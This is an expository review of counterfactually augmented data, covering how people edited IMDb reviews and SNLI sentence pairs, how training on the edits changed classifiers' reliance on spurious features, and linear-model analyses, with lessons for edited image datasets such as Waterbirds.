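# Lessons from counterfactually augmented text data for image counterfactuals

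## Counterfactual pairs in text and in images

A counterfactual pair consists of an example and an edited copy that differs in one chosen respect, usually the one that decides the correct label. Researchers train classifiers, programs that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, on such pairs in the hope that the classifiers will stop relying on cues that accompany a label in the training data but have no bearing on it. The method took hold in text research after Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired people online to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. Image researchers have since applied it to photographs.

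An editor asked to make the negative review "A tedious horror film with a feeble ending" positive, changing only what the new verdict requires, might write "A gripping horror film with a superb ending". This invented pair reverses the verdict but keeps the word "horror". *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in real edits, where each revised "horror" review kept the word and took the opposite label. Simple classifiers trained on the unedited reviews had given "horror" one of their most negative weights and "romance" one of their most positive, although both words name genres and express no opinion.

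One can make an image pair by cutting a gull out of a photograph of the sea and pasting it in front of a bamboo forest. Both pictures show a waterbird, one on water and one on land. This edit changes the accidental cue and leaves the bird alone, which is the reverse of the edit to the review, where the editor changes what decides the label. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds.

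### Features and edits

A feature is any property of an input that a classifier can use. A robust feature keeps the same relation to the label when the setting changes. For example, "superb" is praise for a film, a blender or a restaurant. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation in the training data is real. Horror films may well get worse reviews than romances on a given website, but a classifier that relies on genre will have trouble with reviews of kitchen appliances, which have no genre.

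*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but after deployment it adds nothing about the label beyond what the core part provides.

In their 2019 paper, Kaushik and colleagues gave a causal definition, under which a factor is spurious if changing it would not change which label applies. In their words, "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". The causal and statistical definitions usually pick out the same features, though a cue with no causal role could still predict the label in every dataset anyone tests. The causal definition is attractive because it comes with a procedure, which is to edit the feature and see whether the old label still fits.

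A label-changing edit makes a different label correct, as in the rewritten horror review. A label-preserving edit leaves the same label correct, as when the gull is moved to the forest. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) made both kinds of edit to images in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They erased the object from a picture and filled the hole to match the surroundings, so that the original label no longer applied. They also kept the object and altered everything around it. Erasing a cat makes the picture only "not a cat", whereas editing a negative review turns it into a positive one.

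A seed example is the original that an editor works from. Counterfactually augmented data is a training set that combines original examples with edited copies that have different labels. An edit type is a class of edits that work the same way, such as inserting a negation or changing a number.

### The two text tasks

Most of the evidence on text comes from two tasks. One is sentiment analysis, in which a classifier reads a passage and decides whether the writer's opinion is positive or negative. The passages are usually film reviews from the website IMDb. Stanford distributes the standard collection, which Andrew Maas and colleagues published in 2011, with 25,000 strongly worded reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), by Matt Gardner and colleagues, contains a short example of an original review and its edited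 copy. The original writer had been "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". The edited copy changes these phrases to "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy by the end", and leaves everything else the same, including the writer's remark about a bad review in the paper.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 such pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and online workers wrote the hypotheses without seeing the photos. The workers' instructions included the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." This caption entails "There are animals outdoors," is neutral on whether some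 puppies are running to catch a stick, and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch.

Changing a single word can change an NLI label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) describe a premise in which two children are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the children "are eating something", but replacing "eating" with "drinking" changes the label to contradiction.

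SNLI also has spurious features that come from the workers' habits. A worker who needs a false sentence often uses a negation, so words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the label "contradiction". Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on hypotheses only, and it classified 69% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Without such features, the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label, which describes a relation between two sentences.

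The experiments repeatedly use two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) learns from unlabelled text by using the context on both sides of each word, and researchers then adapt it to a task with a modest amount of labelled data. RoBERTa (Yinhan Liu and colleagues, 2019) is a version of BERT with an improved training procedure.

### Why ordinary training uses spurious features

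Ordinary training minimises a classifier f's average error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. The sum does not record which feature produced a prediction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising it exploits every correlation in the pooled data, whether robust or spurious. Joshi and He make the same point with a linear model in which both kinds of feature relate to the label in the same way, so even unlimited ordinary data would not separate them.

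Waterbirds shows how good a bargain the spurious feature can be. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the contents of its training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly (95%) and misclassifies the other 240. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on this set and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The network had fitted all its training images perfectly, including those 240, so the training error did not reveal the problem. They found the same pattern in NLI, where BERT averaged 82.5% but fell to 65.7% on the worst combination of label and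 negation.

So far the argument gives no reason for ordinary training to favour either kind of feature, but the spurious feature often has an advantage, partly because it adds information. A classifier detects the robust feature imperfectly, and when it is unsure, the background or genre improves its guess. Grunenwald and colleagues measured the effect of giving up that information. They built misleading cues into book reviews, news articles and film plots, and compared ordinary training with a method that penalises features whose relation to the label varies between parts of the training data. On test data with the same cues as the training data, ordinary training did better in all nine set-ups, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When they reversed the cues, it did worse in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

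The other reason is simplicity. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result about a small two-layer network. Each input is a list of values that are +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two values differ, so the network has to consider them jointly. The third value agrees with the label in most examples, and the network can read it off directly. In standard training, the network learns to use the third value first, at an exponential rate, and this hinders it from learning the true rule. If the third value disagrees with the label rarely enough, the trained network almost always predicts the label that matches the third value, even when that label is wrong. This happens even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the third value were uninformative.

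The proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share is fixed, the network does eventually learn the true rule, without forgetting the shortcut. In experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks also retained spurious features even after they had learned the core feature well.

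Training therefore depends on exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 of them from Waterbirds and retrained an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on the worst combination dropped from 74.9% to 33.4%. The starting figure differs from the 60.0% above because the training settings differ. Counterfactual pairs provide exceptions even when too few natural examples can be collected. The edited horror review is a favourable review that contains "horror", and the pasted gull is a waterbird on land.

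Much larger models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images with captions, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% on its worst combination of bird and background. Its low overall score means that backgrounds are probably not its only difficulty. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that takes both images and text, scored 86.5% overall but 70.6% on its worst combination, even though the prompt told it to ignore the background. That gap is harder to attribute to other causes.

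### Measuring whether edited examples help

Test data from the same source as the training data share its spurious features, so a classifier that exploits those features scores well. Waterbirds deals with this by changing how often each kind of bird appears on each background. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background in the training set, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between water and land backgrounds. This works when the researcher knows the spurious feature in advance because they put it there.

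Text researchers mostly lack that knowledge and use an out-of-domain test instead, with data for the same task from a different source than the training data. For a classifier trained on IMDb reviews, that can mean Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, or tweets. For SNLI, the usual choice is MNLI, also called MultiNLI, from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). It has 433,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels, collected in much the same way, but its premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. SNLI's captions describe visible scenes in short sentences and hardly ever involve beliefs, obligations or the order of events. A neural network called ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but only 60.7%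 when trained on MNLI.

An out-of-domain test also needs a suitable baseline, because adding edited copies makes a training set bigger, and more data of almost any kind tends to help. If a classifier trained on seed examples and edits beats one trained on the seed examples alone, the edits may have taught it to ignore spurious features, or it may have benefited only from having more data. An equal-size baseline, trained on as many ordinary examples as the augmented set has in total, separates these explanations. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, made this comparison for NLI with three training sets: about 1,700 seed pairs, the same pairs with their edited copies (8,300 in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on MNLI.

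Comparing an augmented set with a baseline of equal size is fair only if an edited example costs about as much as a new one. The cost ratio is the price of an edited example divided by the price of a new one. At a ratio of one half, the money for 1,000 new examples buys 2,000 edits, so a baseline of equal size would cost more than the augmented set and would be too large.

Research on text is ahead of research on images in controlled tests, rather than in theory or tools. In these tests, people edited the texts by hand, and researchers compared training on the edited data with training on the same amount of ordinary data, measuring performance outside the training domain. The theory of spurious features applies to both words and pixels, and image editing is already largely automatic. Roder and Schweighofer needed hand-made labels for only 287 Waterbirds images to train a network that separates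 birds from backgrounds. The text tests alone cannot settle how well training on edited images works, because they concern edits that change the label, whereas placing a gull in front of a bamboo forest leaves its label the same.

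## How people edited film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 jobs on the site, with an approval rate above 97%. They showed each editor a review, its label and a target label, and told the editor to revise the text so that the target label described it accurately, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

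The third instruction matters most because it keeps the film, its genre and its plot the same while the verdict changes. Without it, an editor could replace the review with a new favourable one, and a collection of such reviews would probably contain as few horror films as the favourable reviews on IMDb do. Editors don't need a list of spurious features in advance, because they only have to know what makes a review favourable. Researchers have kept the rule even where programs have replaced human editors. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies it to an automated editor that changes a spurious feature instead of the label. The editor must leave everything else alone, including awkward phrasing, but may declare an edit infeasible.

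### The reviews

Kaushik and colleagues took the training half of the IMDb collection, dropped the longest fifth of the reviews, and drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, from the remaining 20,000. Two workers revised each one. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision, chosen at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

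They found eight common patterns in the edits. Editors replaced modifiers such as adjectives, inserted new modifiers, inserted longer phrases, changed star ratings, weakened praise with qualifiers, recast facts as hopes, hinted at sarcasm, or presented the same point from a kinder or harsher perspective. One editor raised a rating from 3 stars to 8 and changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a sports film's scenes. Another changed the statement that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". A third put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)".

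The Atlantis and sarcasm edits are subtle because they leave the words of praise in place. Plainer edits seem to have been more common. The words that editors most often removed from negative reviews include "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they most often added include "great", "best" and "amazing".

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the text the editors had changed, using a normalised edit distance that is 0 for identical texts and rises as more of the text differs. The average was 0.14 for reviews, which were about 184 words long. They also found that a ready-made RoBERTa sentiment classifier assigned the intended label to 93.4% of the edited reviews, compared with 98.0% of the originals, so most of the edits evidently worked. Some of the gap may come from classifier errors, because leftover cues in an edited review still point to the old label.

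### Where two editors chose to edit

Kaushik and colleagues had two revisions of each review, so they could compare the editors. They marked every position where an editor had replaced or inserted text, then divided the number of positions marked for both editors by the number marked for at least one. This overlap averaged 25.5% and fell steadily with review length, from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% for those of more than 300.

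The measure is strict. If two editors mark equally many positions, an overlap of 25.5% means that about 41% of each editor's positions match the other's. For a rough comparison, two people who each marked 14% of a text at random would overlap by about 8%. So the editors agreed that certain words had to change, but a review usually allows more than one sufficient set of changes, and a long review allows many.

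The overlap measures only where the edits were made, so it doesn't show that they were varied. Two editors who each swap an adjective for its opposite, but in different sentences, count as disagreeing, although a classifier might learn much the same thing from either edit. Editors who rewrite the same adjective count as agreeing, even if one uses an insult and the other sarcasm. The published training set has only one revision per review, so it leaves out any variety the second editor contributed.

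### Premises and hypotheses

Sentence pairs needed a more elaborate design, because an NLI example has two sentences to edit and two other labels it could take. Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with equal numbers of each of the three labels. In one job, workers kept the premise unchanged and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate job, workers did the same with the premise, keeping the hypothesis unchanged.

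One premise describes an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows in surprise. The original hypothesis, that the man has no glasses, contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" gives an entailment, and "The man wears bifocals" gives a neutral pair. Editing the premise instead often took more ingenuity. To make the hypothesis "He is fishing" false, one editor changed a premise about a man standing on a river bank so that he had "only a camera". Another editor, who had to guarantee that a woman cycling in a competition was tall, made it a competition "for people above 7 ft."

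A different set of workers then checked the labels. Three workers judged each pair, and if they all agreed, Kaushik and colleagues used their label. Otherwise the researchers checked the pair themselves. A seed pair stayed in the dataset only if it had valid edits of both sentences for both new labels, a rule that removed about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 seed pairs for training, each with four edited copies, for a total of 8,330 examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman later compared this set with ordinary SNLI data. The researchers checked the film reviews themselves, without a vote by workers.

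Even with the vote, many labels are debatable. In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) showed a sample of the edited pairs, without the originals, to new annotators, three per pair. The majority chose the intended label for 82.6% of the pairs and a label other than the original for 88.2%. Edits from contradiction to neutral did worst, at 73.4%. Some of the mismatches will be failed edits, but others probably arise because people often disagree about whether a sentence is false or merely unsupported.

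Edits to sentence pairs were also larger relative to text length. Treviso and colleagues measured a distance of 0.42 for SNLI, three times the figure for reviews, as expected when the average text has fewer than eight words. Joshi and He sorted the training pairs by type of edit and found that about 84% involved replacing a short phrase, replacing single words, or inserting words, while 5% changed number words and 3% changed negation. Chen and colleagues found the wording repetitive too. The human edits scored 0.79 on Self-BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the texts in a set resemble one another, compared with 0.23 for edits that they had generated with a language model.

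### Scores on original and edited reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on different mixtures of the reviews and tested each on the 488 original test reviews and separately on their edited copies. The linear classifier in the table is a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

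| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

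After training on originals, the linear classifier scored 51.0% on edited reviews, about as well as a coin toss. The edits did change some of its answers. A classifier that ignored them would give every edited review the same answer as its original, and would score only about 20% because the correct label has flipped. But the new words often didn't shift the linear classifier's total far enough to outweigh the words that remained.

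BERT lost only 5.2 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest this is because it had already learned from much more text, where the same spurious patterns may not have held.

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because their training sets are the same size. For BERT, replacing half the originals with edited copies raised accuracy on edited reviews by 9.0 points and lowered it on originals by 1.7. That loss is about eight of the 488 test reviews, so it could be due to chance, although the linear classifier lost a similar amount. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, used the same reviews with another linear method, logistic regression. Adding the human edits raised its accuracy on edited reviews from 61.5% to 86.9% and left its accuracy on originals almost unchanged, at 81.8%.

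Kaushik and colleagues also tested how well the unedited words alone predict a review's label. They deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained classifiers on the remaining text, which in principle fits either a positive or a negative label. On intact test reviews, the linear classifier scored 57.8% and a small neural network 60.2%, while BERT, at 49.2%, did no better than guessing. The remaining text therefore contains some cues to the label, but they are fairly weak.

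### Why "horror" loses its weight

Word counts explain the change in the linear classifier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror", 70 negative and 30 positive. Editors leave the word in place and the labels are reversed, so the edited copies add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing it. The combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "horror" in them, so the word no longer predicts the label.

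The same holds for any word that editors leave alone. If it occurs in p positive and n negative originals, it occurs in p + n positive and n + p negative reviews of the combined set. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that Kaushik and colleagues also tested, gives each word a weight of roughly

ln( share of positive reviews with the word ÷ share of negative reviews with the word ).

The original training set is almost evenly split, with 856 positive and 851 negative reviews, so the weight of "horror" there is about ln(30/70) = −0.85. In the combined set, each label has 1,707 reviews, and the weight is ln(100/100) = 0. The weight of "superb" does not fall to zero, because editors remove the word from reviews they are making negative and add it, or something like it, to reviews they are making positive.

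A support vector machine sets all its weights jointly, so the cancellation need not be exact, but in practice it was close. The linear classifier relied heavily on words such as "horror", "romantic", "script" and "minutes" when trained on only the originals or only the edited copies, but not when trained on both.

Neither the originals nor the edited copies would be enough alone. In the edited copies, "horror" has a weight of +0.85, so it is as strong a cue as before, but for the opposite label. This helps explain why the classifier trained only on edited reviews scored just 58.3% on originals. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in a smaller set of IMDb reviews edited by experts. Every edit flipped the label, and the edited copies alone showed correlations between single words and labels much like those in the originals. They also examined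 edited yes/no questions, where slightly under half of the edits changed the answer, and the edited questions alone were almost free of such correlations. They recommend flipping the label in about half of the edits if the edited set is meant to be free of these correlations by itself.

The cancellation also depends on how many originals have an edited copy. In the Kindle book reviews that Wang and Culotta studied, the word "free" had a weight of −1.41 because reviewers often complained about free books. They made edited copies automatically by swapping words such as "boring" for their opposites, but the program could not do this for every review, and the weight of "free" shrank only to −0.919.

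The last row of the review table has the same problem on a larger scale, with eleven originals for every edited copy. If the originals contained 770 negative and 330 positive "horror" reviews, adding the 100 edited copies would move the weight only from −0.85 to −0.69. Accordingly, the linear classifier scored 76.2% on edited reviews after this training, compared with 87.3% after training on a balanced set of 3,414. Naive Bayes fell from 91.2% to 48.4%. BERT's accuracy hardly fell, at 93.9%, so this arithmetic is a poor guide to how large pretrained models behave.

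### Scores on sentence pairs

BERT had much more trouble with edited sentence pairs than with edited reviews, especially when the premise was the sentence that had changed.

| Training pairs | Originals | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 originals and edited copies | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
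| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

After training on 1,670 original pairs, BERT labeled 39.7% of the pairs with edited premises correctly, compared with 34.6% for always giving the most common label. Training on three hundred times as much ordinary data raised BERT's accuracy only to 54.3%. Training on the 8,300 mixed pairs raised it to 64.6%, but BERT then scored 4.3 points lower on the original pairs than it did after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

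Edited premises are hard for a classifier that relies on the hypothesis, because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. The hypothesis-only network trained on 500,000 original pairs got 69.0% of the original test pairs right. It gave the same answer for an original and its two copies with edited premises, so whenever it was right about the original, it was wrong about both copies. When it was wrong about the original, it was right about one of the two copies. It should therefore score half of 31%, or 15.5%, on edited premises, and it scored 15.4%.

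When Kaushik and colleagues retrained this network on the 8,300 mixed pairs, its accuracy on original pairs fell from 69.0% to 44.0%. The second training set was also sixty times smaller than the first. With 8,300 ordinary pairs the network scored 60.2%, so the smaller training set accounts for about 9 of the 25 points lost and the edits for about 16. The edits lower accuracy by giving the network contradictory examples, since three of the five versions of each pair have the same hypothesis, each with a different label.

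The network still did better than the 34.7% it would get by always choosing the most common label. One likely reason is that the other two versions have rewritten hypotheses, each of which appears with only one label, so a worker's writing habits can still reveal the label.

### Telling edited reviews from originals

A classifier that could recognise edited text could do well on both original and edited reviews while still relying on spurious cues. It could count "horror" against a film in an original review and in its favour in an edited one. Kaushik and colleagues raised a version of this worry and trained models to distinguish original from edited text. BERT was correct for 77.3% of reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. For sentence pairs, its accuracy was within about 3 points of the 66.7% achieved by always choosing the larger group.

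The edited reviews therefore contain recognisable traces of editing, though many can be mistaken for originals. The experiment does not show whether the sentiment classifiers used those traces. The linear classifier could not have followed the two-rule strategy, since it has a single weight for "horror", but BERT could have.

Another reason to be careful with BERT's 95.1% on edited reviews is that the edited test and training reviews came from the same website, and workers from the same pool wrote them under the same instructions. Edited reviews also seem to be easier than natural ones once a classifier has trained on others like them. With 1,707 training examples in each case, the linear classifier scored 91.2% when trained and tested on edited reviews, but only 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. Joshi and He later found that NLI classifiers generally do best on the edit types they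 trained on. A high score on edited test data therefore shows that a classifier has learned to follow edits of this sort, not that it has improved outside the training domain. Kaushik and colleagues tested for that improvement separately, on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

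## Why a complete edit removes reliance on a spurious feature

Word counts explain why "horror" stops predicting the label once edited copies are added to the originals. But they treat each word separately, and most classifiers weigh all the features of an input together. Joshi and He studied how features are weighed together in a linear model small enough to solve by hand.

### The linear model with ordinary data

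Each example in the model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a set of robust features xᵣ and a set of spurious features xₛ. The robust features equal yμᵣ plus random noise, and the spurious features equal yμₛ plus random noise, where μᵣ and μₛ are fixed lists of numbers. Positive and negative examples therefore cluster on opposite sides of zero. In a new setting, the robust features keep this pattern, but the spurious ones may not. Joshi and He adopted this model from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), who devised it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

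The classifier computes a score, wᵣ·xᵣ + wₛ·xₛ, and predicts the positive label if the score is above zero. Least squares picks the weights wᵣ and wₛ that minimise the average of (y − score)².

In the simplest case there is one feature of each kind, both means are 1, and the noise has variance 1. Each feature is then the label plus its own noise. The average of xᵣ² is 2, with 1 coming from the label and 1 from the noise, and the same goes for xₛ². The average of xᵣxₛ is 1, because the two features share the label but not the noise. The averages of xᵣy and xₛy are also 1. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

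2wᵣ + wₛ = 1

wᵣ + 2wₛ = 1

The solution is wᵣ = wₛ = 1/3. Swapping the two features leaves the equations unchanged, so least squares gives the spurious feature as much weight as the robust one. With several features of each kind, and μᵣ and μₛ both of length 1, the weights are μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3.

### The same model after a complete edit

An edit turns an example with label y into one with label −y. Joshi and He shift the robust features by −2yμᵣ, the change that makes the edited example most typical of its new label. In the simple case, this shift moves the centre of the robust feature from +1 to −1 for positive examples and from −1 to +1 for negative ones. The edit leaves the spurious feature unchanged.

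In the edited copies, xᵣ times the new label still averages 1, because both have changed sign. But xₛ times the new label averages −1, and so does xᵣxₛ. Pooling equal numbers of originals and copies cancels these last two averages against the +1 in the originals, which leaves

2wᵣ = 1

2wₛ = 0

so the weights are 1/2 and 0, or μᵣ/2 and 0 in the general case.

The edit has removed the spurious feature's correlation with the label, which is the cancellation that the word counts showed, and its correlation with the robust feature. In fact, xₛ now has the same distribution for both labels and is independent of xᵣ, so it would not help a nonlinear classifier with enough data either.

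The model also shows what this costs. The following accuracies come from the weights above and the normal distribution.

| Spurious feature at test time | Ordinary training | Originals and complete edits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 84% |
| Unrelated to the label | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed | 50% | 84% |

A model that stops using the spurious feature loses 8 points on data like the training data and gains 8 points on data where the feature is uninformative. The loss is consistent with BERT's small losses on original reviews and sentence pairs when edited copies replaced some of the ordinary training examples.

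With eleven originals for every edited copy, as in the largest mixed set of reviews, the cancellation is only partial. The causal feature's weight is about 0.39, and the spurious feature's weight is about 0.25, only a quarter lower than it was without the copies.

Real linear classifiers change in the predicted direction. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) compared the most heavily weighted features of models trained with and without edited text. Without edited text, the top 20 features included "script" for sentiment, "football" for sexism and "wrong" for hate speech. With edited text, the lists had fewer such words and more words that express emotion, refer to gender or insult a group. In logistic regression, words from standard lists of relevant vocabulary moved up the ranking, clearly for sentiment and less so for sexism and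 hate speech. The difference for sentiment and sexism was much smaller with another way of choosing the relevant words.

### A cause observed with noise

Kaushik and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, gave a different account of why a classifier uses a spurious feature in the first place. In their model a hidden factor z influences two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y. For film reviews, z might be the film's budget, x₁ the merits that the review describes, and x₂ its horror vocabulary. With all coefficients and variances set to 1, the model is

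x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = z + noise

y = x₁ + noise

Here y is a number, such as a rating. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are both 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with y are 2 and 1. For two features, the least-squares weight on x₁ is

[Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₂, y)] ÷ [Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²]

which comes to (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1. Swapping the roles of the features gives (2 − 2)/3 = 0 for x₂. Horror vocabulary does correlate with the rating, but it adds nothing for a classifier that can see the film's merits exactly.

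Now suppose that the classifier sees x₁ only through extra noise with variance s. The variance of x₁ rises to 2 + s, and the other quantities stay the same. The weights become

x₁: 3/(3 + 2s)

x₂: s/(3 + 2s)

Without noise, the weights on the cause and the other feature are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and as s grows they approach 0 and 0.5. The noisier the classifier's measurement of the cause, the more it relies on the other feature, which carries some information about the cause through z.

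Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of examples represents the meaning of a text imperfectly. They argue that this has an effect similar to measurement noise, although text is not noisy in the way a thermometer reading is. For example, a classifier that often misses sarcasm has only a noisy measure of the writer's opinion.

A complete edit removes the reliance on x₂ even though the noise remains. The editor sets x₁ according to the target label, regardless of z, so x₂ no longer correlates with x₁ or y. If x₁ keeps its variance of 2 and the noise variance is 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 2/3 and 0.

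### Two readings of an edit

In the account above, features cause the label. This fits a dataset in which annotators read each document before labeling it. Editing a review then intervenes on the cause by replacing the words that determine the label.

The label can also be a cause of the input. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction "anticausal" when the input is an effect of the thing to be predicted. In its example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces a handwritten image, from which a classifier has to recover the 7. Likewise, a reviewer writes "tedious" because they dislike the film. On this reading, the researchers intervene on the label by asking for a positive review, and the editor simulates the review that would have followed, with everything else about it held constant.

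In the anticausal model of Kaushik and colleagues, a spurious feature can be useful even without extra noise. The label produces x₁, and a separate trait, correlated with the label through z, produces the spurious feature x₂. With all coefficients and variances at 1, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.625 and 0.125. x₂ helps predict the label because x₁ is an imperfect sign of it. Joshi and He's model is also anticausal, which they consider usual for sentiment and NLI data. Under both readings, an ideal edit breaks the link between the label and the spurious feature.

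The data alone may not reveal which reading is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that one can read the relation between the label and the robust features in their model in either direction. They also avoid the word "spurious", because a correlation between a label and a feature it causes is not spurious in the causal sense.

An editor would make different changes under each reading. Someone who had loved a film would probably not have written the hostile review with its adjectives reversed. They might have focused on other scenes or written less. The instruction to make no unnecessary changes therefore seems to fit the causal reading better.

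### Replacing words with random words

Under the noise model, extra noise on the cause should push a classifier towards spurious features and reduce its performance most outside the training domain. Extra noise on the spurious feature should have the opposite effect. For instance, at s = 1, adding more noise to x₂ moves the weights from 0.6 and 0.2 towards 2/3 and 0.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original training reviews. They treated the words that editors had changed as the cause and the remaining words as everything else. They replaced a growing share of one group with random words from the vocabulary, retrained the classifiers, and measured accuracy on IMDb reviews and on data from other sources, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent when they replaced none of the words, all the edited words, or all the unedited words. The linear classifier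 is again a support vector machine.

| Test data | Linear, none | Linear, edited | Linear, unedited | BERT, none | BERT, edited | BERT, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Tweets | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |

The linear classifier behaves as predicted. On IMDb, each kind of noise lowered its accuracy by 10 or 11 points. On Yelp, noise in the edited words lowered its accuracy by 28.4 points, to chance level, while noise in the unedited words raised it by 1.5 points. With only half the unedited words replaced, accuracy reached 84.1%.

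BERT's results fit the theory less well. Noise in the edited words lowered its Yelp score by 31.4 points, but noise in the unedited words also lowered it by 13.6 points, where the theory had suggested a gain. One likely reason is that replacing all the unedited words destroys much more text. Editors changed only a small part of each review, so this leaves a few meaningful words surrounded by nonsense, and BERT depends on context. Replacing roughly a sixth of the unedited words would damage about as much text as replacing all the edited ones. With 10% or 20% of the unedited words replaced, BERT scored about 85% on Yelp, compared with 52.3% when all the edited words were replaced.

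BERT's baseline figures also look doubtful. Its accuracies of 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on edited ones are identical to those in the 2019 paper, yet replacing just 10% of the unedited words raised accuracy on edited reviews to 92.8%. Other ways of choosing words to replace brought similar jumps. The baseline run may have had different training settings, so it is safer to compare the two kinds of noise with each other than with the baseline.

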